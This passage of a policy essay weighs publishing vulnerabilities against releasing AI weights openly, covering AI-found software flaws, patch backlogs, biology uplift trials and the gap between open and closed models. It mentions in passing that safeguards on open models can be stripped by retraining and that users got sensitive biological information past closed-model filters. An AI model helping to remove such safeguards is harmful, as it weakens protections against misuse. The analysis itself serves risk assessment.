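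Three more factors affect only the defenders' side:

- How many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem.
- Whether an effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be basic to how the system works. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence.
- What it costs to spread the solution. A company can change its own website for every visitor at once, whereas a new kind of lock helps only the people who install it.

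These factors matter more when an attack could do more damage. Researchers can also publish a general result without the code, release defensive tools first, or share details only with people who can fix the problem.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth and better medicine. Those benefits could still justify publishing something that makes attacks easier.

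### Why people of middling ability gain most

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Less able people cannot use it, and the most able would have found it anyway.

| | Nothing published | Paper only | Paper and ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 0 | 1 | 100 |
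| 100 competent programmers | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 experts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 51 | 170 |

The paper adds 36 possible attackers, nearly all of them competent programmers. The tool adds another 119, mostly novices. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even experts gain a good deal from the paper.

Publishing a weakness can do harm even if the most capable attackers already know about it. A foreign intelligence service may well be able to reproduce a result, but many other attackers cannot.

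Defenders also differ in how much they gain from publication. A large technology company might have found the weakness itself, while a small charity may be unable to use a technical paper. The charity is protected only when somebody turns the paper into an update that installs automatically.

### Patches, locks, viruses and centrifuges

The largest differences between fields come from whether a solution exists and what it costs to spread.

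| What researchers publish | Is there a solution? | Cost of spreading it |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch within weeks | Very low |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Replace the whole system | High, because somebody has to change each lock by hand |
| How to make a virus that has no vaccine | None yet | Does not arise |
| How to enrich uranium | Only minor protection, such as shelters | High, and the research does not help |

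In many large buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens all of them. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys, which is a serious loss because they are useful. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the normal practice of his own field. His paper could help someone choosing locks for a new building, but it did much less for the owner of a large building that already had master-keyed locks.

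Publishing research on a dangerous virus can favour defence if it leads to a treatment within a reasonable time. For some viruses, such as HIV, decades of work have not produced a vaccine. Respirators and filters offer some protection against an airborne virus even without a vaccine, but they are no reason to publish instructions for making the virus, because the instructions don't make filters work any better.

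Nuclear engineering is the clearest case against publication. If scientists had published how to enrich uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that fear of retaliation may restrain both sides, but that fear doesn't make an attack easier to stop.

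They expected many misuses of AI to resemble the lock problem, because the weakness is often an ordinary social habit. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software patch can't change. A detection system might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

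### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of publishing software flaws assumes that a patch is easy to create, fully removes the flaw and spreads easily. AI tools have since tested all three assumptions by greatly increasing the number of known flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 were disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July.

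In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects search their software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, using its models. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
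| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed. Anthropic says a shortage of people has delayed reports of many confirmed flaws. Meanwhile, maintainers cannot fix flaws they do not know about, and an attacker with a good model could find the same ones, as the duplicate reports to the Linux kernel suggest.

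Patching has become faster, but the backlog of unpatched flaws has still grown. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 had been patched. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three.

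This comparison is somewhat unfair to the maintainers. Many of the reports came from a free scanning service that opened only in October, so maintainers had little time to act on them. The totals also changed when Anthropic found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But he agrees with part of its criticism, because the 94% confirmation rate applies only to the sixth of the findings that outside firms reviewed.

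The quality of the reports varies widely between projects. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers had rejected 19 because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and not yet assessed nine. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. But in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, says he received 372 reports at once and found no false positives.

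Good reports also take work to act on. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code, and one person maintains it as a hobby, with a policy of fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. Dealing with Firefox's 271 flaws took more than 100 developers about two months. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people will work on a solution, and that number differs greatly between these two open-source programs.

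AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) talks to one of the people who ran a study in which about half of the AI-written patches failed. The automated tools in the DARPA challenge did only slightly better. A failed patch can be worse than none if it helps attackers find the flaw without fixing it.

### How soon attackers strike and owners patch

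A patch costs almost nothing to copy but may be expensive to install. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In one week of November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Hendrix and Faler think the rush to patch may have caused them. A bank that tests each patch first avoids some of these failures but leaves the flaw unpatched for longer.

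Patching was already slow before the recent surge. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, from November 2024 to October 2025, 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers broke in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords.

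Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. In 2018, they first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, the average was one day before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it then moved to seven days before the patch.

These averages cover only flaws that attackers use, which are a small minority. VulnCheck found attacks on two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. Some attacks probably go unnoticed, and many of the flaws have been public for only a few months, but attackers still use far fewer flaws than are found.

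A negative average time from patch to exploitation is partly an argument for publishing flaws. If attackers are using a flaw before the software's makers have a patch, secrecy mainly keeps the victims from knowing about it. But other attackers also learn about the flaw when it is published, and then the speed of patching matters most.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw exists on many machines. Attackers break into five machines a day if only a few of them know about the flaw, and 20 a day if many do. Publishing it raises the rate to 40 a day at first, but the rate then falls in proportion to the share of machines whose owners have installed the patch.

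| What happens to the flaw | Break-ins over a year |
|---|---|
| Secret, known to few attackers | about 1,800 |
| Secret, known to many attackers | 7,300 |
| Published, half the remaining machines patched every 2 days | about 115 |
| Published, half the remaining machines patched every 43 days | about 2,500 |
| Published, no patch possible | 14,600 |

If machines update themselves within days, publication is far better than secrecy. If owners take 43 days to patch, publication is worse when few attackers know of the flaw and much better when many do. When no patch is possible, as with master-key locks, publication is the worst choice whether few or many attackers know. Publication starts to do more harm than good when patching takes longer than about 32 days if few attackers know, or about 159 days if many do.

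AI may be shortening the time defenders have between a patch and the first attacks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source developers work in public, so such clues can appear before the flaw is announced. A long period of secrecy therefore gives less protection than it used to. Since October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it had received an "avalanche" of them.

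Governments are trying to speed up the installation of patches. In June 2026 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers were using AI (Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Before that, agencies mostly had 14 to 21 days for flaws that attackers were already using. Less urgent flaws now have deadlines of 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade, depending on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*).

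Many agencies would have to work much faster than a typical organisation to meet the three-day deadline, which is about a fourteenth of the 43-day median. They can also meet it by switching the system off or disconnecting it from the internet, which stops the attack but causes an outage.

An early test came in October, when attackers used flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to address them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). It was unclear at the time how many attacks had succeeded.

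Analysts already disagreed before the surge about who would gain from AI. In *Tipping the Scales*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) worried that defenders might not be able to afford to run the best models on all their systems. He added that attackers lose less when an AI tool makes a mistake. Lohn, in a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more hopeful. If defenders "can keep up with faster discoveries", Lohn argued, they could use their ability to delay and obstruct an intruder to gain more from AI than attackers do.

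Withers's argument about cost is weaker for shared open-source code, because one search can protect every user. It is much stronger for software a company wrote for itself, because nobody else will search it. Lohn's condition doesn't seem to hold at the moment, since organisations were becoming slower at patching even before the number of known flaws doubled. It may hold later if easily found flaws become scarcer. Linus Torvalds said in November that he saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches to Linux had peaked.

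### Water, power and hospitals

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, reportedly gave a bleaker forecast the same month, warning that there will not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Infrastructure equipment is harder to patch than an office computer.

Machines in utilities and hospitals last much longer than their makers support the software. A water company may run the same pump controller for twenty years, and by then its maker may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping the pump, so engineers wait for a planned shutdown that might come once a year. Hospitals often have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to test a patch, because a faulty patch could harm patients. Small utilities may have no security staff.

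Systems that are still supported can also go unpatched. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Most of the infected machines ran a supported version of Windows, but the hospitals had not installed the patch Microsoft had issued two months earlier.

Makers of such devices also use code written by others. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library common in small devices, that could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but device makers must then add the new version to their own software, and each owner has to install the update. Anthropic warns that a patch it counts may not be widely installed. In an early update on Glasswing, it wrote that the bottleneck was the human capacity to check flaws, report them, and "design and deploy patches" (Anthropic).

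For such equipment, publishing a software flaw can resemble publishing the weakness in master-key locks. The owner's best response may be to disconnect the controller from the internet, filter the messages that reach it, and make sure staff can still run the plant by hand. CSET warns that removing manual controls could make systems less resilient during an attack. When browsers and pump controllers use the same software library, it is hard for someone who finds a flaw in it to decide when to publish, because a date that suits the browsers is far too early for the pumps.

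### HAWK: a weakness found before anyone depended on it

A system is easiest to repair before anyone has installed it. In 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for new digital signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The designers of one candidate, HAWK, included researchers at Leiden University and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

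HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to be as secure as before. This would remove many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

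Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, while NIST was still considering the scheme.

Nearly every factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favoured publishing the attack on HAWK. Attackers gained almost nothing, because no product used HAWK. Defenders could solve the problem completely by choosing another scheme, and spreading that solution took no effort. The attack made a promising candidate much less attractive, but no bank or hospital had to change anything. Such failures are a normal part of choosing a standard. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

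The HAWK attack was also easy to check, because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Mythos took about a week to find another attack, on a weakened practice version of the widely used AES cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. If AI produces many attacks that take this long to check, defenders may have to decide whether to replace a system before they know if the attack on it works.

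Replacing cryptography already in use is far slower. Many digital signatures relied on SHA-1, a method of reducing a document to a short fingerprint. Researchers published a serious weakness in it in 2005, but the main web browsers didn't stop accepting SHA-1 certificates until 2017, the year in which researchers first produced two different documents with the same fingerprint. NIST wants the last uses to end by 2030, 25 years after the weakness was published.

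The delay occurs because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and some devices have the old one built into their hardware. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal agencies to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. That is about 71,000 times the cost of finding the attack on HAWK. The comparison is loose, because the move covers many systems and protects against a different threat, but it gives an idea of how much cheaper it is to find a weakness before deployment.

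Deciding whether to publish would be much harder if researchers found an attack on cryptography in use. Anthropic raises this possibility and says universities, governments and industry need to work out what researchers should do. Keeping the attack secret would give software makers time to prepare a replacement. But if finding it cost only $100,000, others with a comparable model could probably find it too, and the secret might not last the years needed for a replacement.

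The damage also depends on what the cryptography protects. Users of a broken signature scheme can stop trusting old keys and sign important documents again with a new scheme. But when encryption fails, a new scheme protects only future messages. An eavesdropper who has stored the old ones can read them, however quickly users switch.

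## Should powerful AI models be openly released?

Publishing a software flaw tells everyone about one weakness, and the software's makers can respond with one patch. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model gives everyone a general ability, which may include finding thousands of flaws or planning experiments in biology. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The model gives real help with serious harm.
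2. Some people who would misuse that help cannot get it now.
3. Defenders cannot make up the difference in time.
4. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

If all four are true of a model, releasing it openly makes serious harm more likely, though the benefits could still outweigh the harm. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this argument early and in full in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the worst misuse. But they expected some later models to be too risky to release openly, "at least initially".

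### How much AI helps novices in biology

AI clearly helps with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people may get more out of them with practice.

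Models also do well on written questions about practical work. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model correctly answered 43.8% of questions, while virologists correctly answered 22.1% of those in their specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

The evidence from real laboratories is much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The developers' misuse filters were switched off, so they do not explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

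Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 12 participants with AI succeeded out of 56 who had seemed to start from a correct plan. Only 29 had a workable plan, so as many as 41% of those 29 may have managed the practical part. They may have been more able than the rest, but the reanalysis still weakens the case that a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for novices, which many readers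 thought the trial had proved. The paper adds that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, goes further and argues that governments should not rely on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection. Automated laboratories may eventually do some of the practical work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments, but people built it, supply it and step in when equipment fails. That work does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

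The evidence that AI gives real help is therefore strong for planning but weak for laboratory work. Both trials used models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. In software, AI already clearly helps attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

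### What a new release adds

A model adds little risk if people who would misuse it can already get the same help elsewhere. Analysts call this added risk marginal risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*), so keeping gpt-oss private would have denied attackers very little.

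The American company Reflection used the same reasoning for its Beam model. In a small trial, it tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was already public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was an outlier, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A trial that small cannot show this. At most, it gives no sign that Beam helps novices much more than Kimi K3 does.

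Comparing each model only with the last one also hides gradual increases in risk. If ten releases in a row each make an attack 10% more likely to succeed, each looks harmless, but together they make success 2.6 times as likely. To learn what its own release changes, a developer should compare its model with those already available. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should compare what would happen if they all released their models with what would happen if none did.

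Safeguards on closed models can also fail. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. A closed model's developer can tighten its filters after such a failure, but the same failure is permanent once a model's weights are open.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers cannot recall published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. A government would not know where to look for the copies. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

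The permanence of an open release matters more because the model's safeguards may not last. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users of an open model can often remove this training easily. Seger and colleagues add that releasing a safer version later does not help, because someone who wants to misuse the model has every reason to keep the old one.

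A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it.

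Filtering is also less durable in some specialised models. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its open model of genomes. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with further training. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder, which may stop a novice but probably not a well-equipped laboratory.

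Filtering training data suits biology better than software. A model trained on little material about dangerous viruses can still be very useful to most people, but a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help fix one.

### How capabilities spread

Keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this spread to better chips and algorithms, which mean that a dollar spent on training buys a more capable model each year. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again (the performance effect).

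The companies that spend the most therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, and others follow more cheaply. According to Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, and better chips doubled the computation per dollar about every two years. Together, these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the same rates applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, a follower could match it for $28 million after one year and about $2 million after three.

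If the leading developers keep their weights private, defenders can use the leaders' models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This advantage lasts until someone else catches up. Publishing the weights ends it immediately, because a follower can download the model and pay only to run it. Pilz and colleagues warn that the advantage may not be enough in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier that even a better model does not protect people.

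An AI developer's lead is also less useful for tasks where extra capability stops improving the result. If a model is already good enough to plan a particular attack, a better model helps the attacker little more, and it may not give the defender a remedy.

### The current gap

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed models on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

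Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it averaged four months from January to May 2026. For cyber skills, which matter more here, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, according to Hedlin.

Even these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Raschka adds that companies may reach a score privately long before they release a model. That extra time helps defenders only if the companies let them use the unreleased model or warn them about what it can do.

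### Is the gap long enough?

Three to seven months is long enough for some defences and far too short for others.

| Defence | Time it has taken | Ready within three to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing patch | Median of 43 days | Usually, where owners patch at all |
| Patching the flaws Anthropic reported | 12% patched after nearly seven months | No |
| Designing, testing and authorising a vaccine | 342 days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | No |
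| Opening a temporary road or span | 12 to 27 days | Yes, if the site is suitable |
| Replacing a bridge | 11 months to more than six years | No |

For software, the gap would be long enough if people only had to install existing patches. But Anthropic has reported so many flaws that maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog at their recent rate of about three patches a day.

Even a quick patch can give attackers an opening. Open-source developers publish a fix before every user has it, and Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that an open-weight model can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Attackers can then exploit the flaw in the few days or weeks before the update reaches users, however far the model is behind the frontier. Developers can shorten this window by shipping the fix as soon as they publish it.

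Nobody can start making a vaccine for an engineered pathogen before knowing what the pathogen is, so the months before open models catch up with closed ones are better spent on protection that works against any airborne microbe. RAND's plan to buy respirators for vital workers within a year would still take longer than that, so governments would have to start before a closed model showed a dangerous ability in biology.

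The gap hardly matters for bridges, because a saboteur still has to get explosives to the bridge and avoid arrest, and a chatbot helps little with either. A government can also store temporary spans whether or not AI developers release their models openly.

### A million users

Critics of open release often point out that it takes only one person to cause a catastrophe. If *n* people could each cause one with probability *p*, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

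1 − (1 − p)^n

With a million users and a one-in-a-million chance each, this probability is 63%. It depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. The last two columns of the table show the probability if AI multiplies *p* by 1.4, the central estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, or by 2.6, the top of their range.

| Chance for each of a million users (*p*) | Chance of at least one catastrophe | *p* × 1.4 | *p* × 2.6 |
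|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 13% | 23% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 75% | 93% |

The trial measured success in laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these columns are only illustrative. They do show that modest help matters a great deal unless the danger is already very small.

The past puts only a loose upper limit on *p*. Suppose a million people have had the skill to start a pandemic for 20 years, and none has done so. That makes a yearly *p* above about 1 in 7 million unlikely, but a figure just below that would still mean a 14% chance of a catastrophe every year. People who gained the skill through years of training, among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong, may also be less dangerous than people who get it from a model in a week.

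Physical obstacles can reduce *p* more than AI raises it. Even a model that can plan an attack perfectly cannot deliver the materials. Suppose that, of a million users, 100 want to cause a pandemic, ten of those seriously try, and each of the ten has a one in ten chance of getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and avoiding arrest. On average one succeeds, which gives the 63% chance of at least one pandemic. If DNA companies screen orders better and the police do more, so that each of the ten has only a one in a hundred chance, the chance of at least one pandemic falls to about 9.5%.

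The formula also assumes that users' chances are independent, which is doubtful if they all get the same advice from the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advice works at all, and if it does, each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Each user's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 10%. If the advice does work, however, about ten attackers will succeed. One success could also raise *p* by encouraging imitators.

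When the damage from an attack doesn't spread, the average loss is a better measure of risk than the chance of at least one attack. If each person who successfully misuses a model breaks one bridge, the average number of bridges lost equals the average number of successful attackers, and a government can plan for that. A contagious pathogen is different because a single release may reach everybody.

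The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument of this kind in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. A few people in any large population would want to use one, and no present-day government could stop them all.

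Bostrom doesn't claim to know that a black ball exists. If one does, he thinks a society could survive it only by changing drastically, for example with very effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. He acknowledges that such powers could lead to tyranny. His argument is a strong reason not to publish a model that would give millions of people the means to start a pandemic. But it does little to justify keeping every capable model closed, because most harmful technologies are grey balls, which societies manage with police, repair and better defences.

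### The case for openness

Releasing a model's weights lets more people use it for defence. A large bank can buy access to the best closed model, but a small water company or a volunteer programmer may not be able to afford it. Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly and repeat a test on the same version years later. With a closed model, they can test only what the developer allows, and the developer may replace the model before they finish.

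Richard Socher argues that cheap AI will let defenders cover every point of attack. If he is right, wide access to powerful models should help them do so sooner, at least in software, where defenders can change the code and attackers with the same model cannot.

Poorer countries and small communities gain too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with no real commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but it also reports that developers get open models into everyday use less often than closed ones. The obstacle developers name most often is the cost of computing.

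None of these examples requires a model that could help to build a weapon, so much of the case for openness applies to models that critics such as Seger and colleagues would be happy to release. The dispute is about a few models near the frontier.

The best argument for openness is that if only a few companies have the strongest models, those companies and the governments that can give them orders decide who may defend themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A hospital in Nairobi that depends on such a model could lose it because of a decision in Washington. Nobody can take back an open model, which alarms critics but makes it dependable for the hospital. Open weights spread this power only partly, though,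 because the largest models still need expensive computers.

Withholding a model may also achieve little if other developers release theirs. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, so that users do not have to choose Chinese ones. Safer models would protect ordinary users from a model's mistakes and biases, but would do little against attackers, who can remove the safeguards or choose another model.

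The case for open release is strong for software, because more people with good models can find and fix more flaws. It is weak for biology, because giving more people the instructions for a virus does not produce a vaccine any sooner. Biologists would lose something if developers held back the most capable biological models, but most could still get access through an institution that checks who they are.

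### Options between open and closed

A developer can release a model in stages, first to testers, then to paying customers while running it on the developer's own computers, and finally as weights. It can stop if something goes wrong at any stage before the last. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it published larger and larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months and watched for misuse. Two recent graduates built and published their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI released it. Staged release therefore works only while nobody else can build the same model, and judging by Raschka's figures, that period now seems to last only months.

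Giving defenders early access makes better use of those months. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main example. The developer has to decide who counts as a defender, and large companies are easier to check than small ones. The developer has to pay for people as well as models, because maintainers already receive far more reports than they can handle. Early access is less useful in biology, where the slow steps are trials, factories and deliveries.

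Filtering the training data is the only one of these measures that still has some effect after the weights are public. It combines well with staged release, since a developer could offer the full model to vetted biologists on its own computers and publish the weights of a filtered version for everyone else.

Governments could also have separate rules for biological models, which are usually much smaller than general ones and so aren't covered by rules based on size. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Guerra and colleagues at RAND propose restricting the most dangerous datasets, which would have a similar aim.

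Such rules would have the considerable advantage of leaving most open software alone. But they would miss part of the danger if they covered only specialised models, because the novices in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study used general chatbots. A better rule would apply to any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, whatever else it can do. That requires good tests, and the small trial of Beam shows how uncertain such tests still are.

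### What developers and governments do now

Developers are deciding case by case whether to release their models openly. Moonshot and Amazon published their strongest open models within the past five weeks. Anthropic, whose models lead Raschka's ranking, keeps the weights of its best models private. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it".

American policy on testing AI models has changed quickly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber skills would need testing and that American open-weight models would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan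 to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Just over a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House had still not published the testing framework in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

Exempting open models from government testing before release seems to be a mistake, since testing is most valuable when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The exemption makes some sense while open models are months behind closed ones, because the government will already have tested closed models with similar skills. But a closed model may have passed only because its developer could watch for misuse, and an open model with the same skills would not have that protection.

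Much of the American debate is now about competition with China. The House Homeland Security Committee's report recommends finding out where companies already use Chinese open models and building an American alternative. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open weights. This protection would encourage more releases, so lawmakers would do well to make it depend on serious testing for biological risk.

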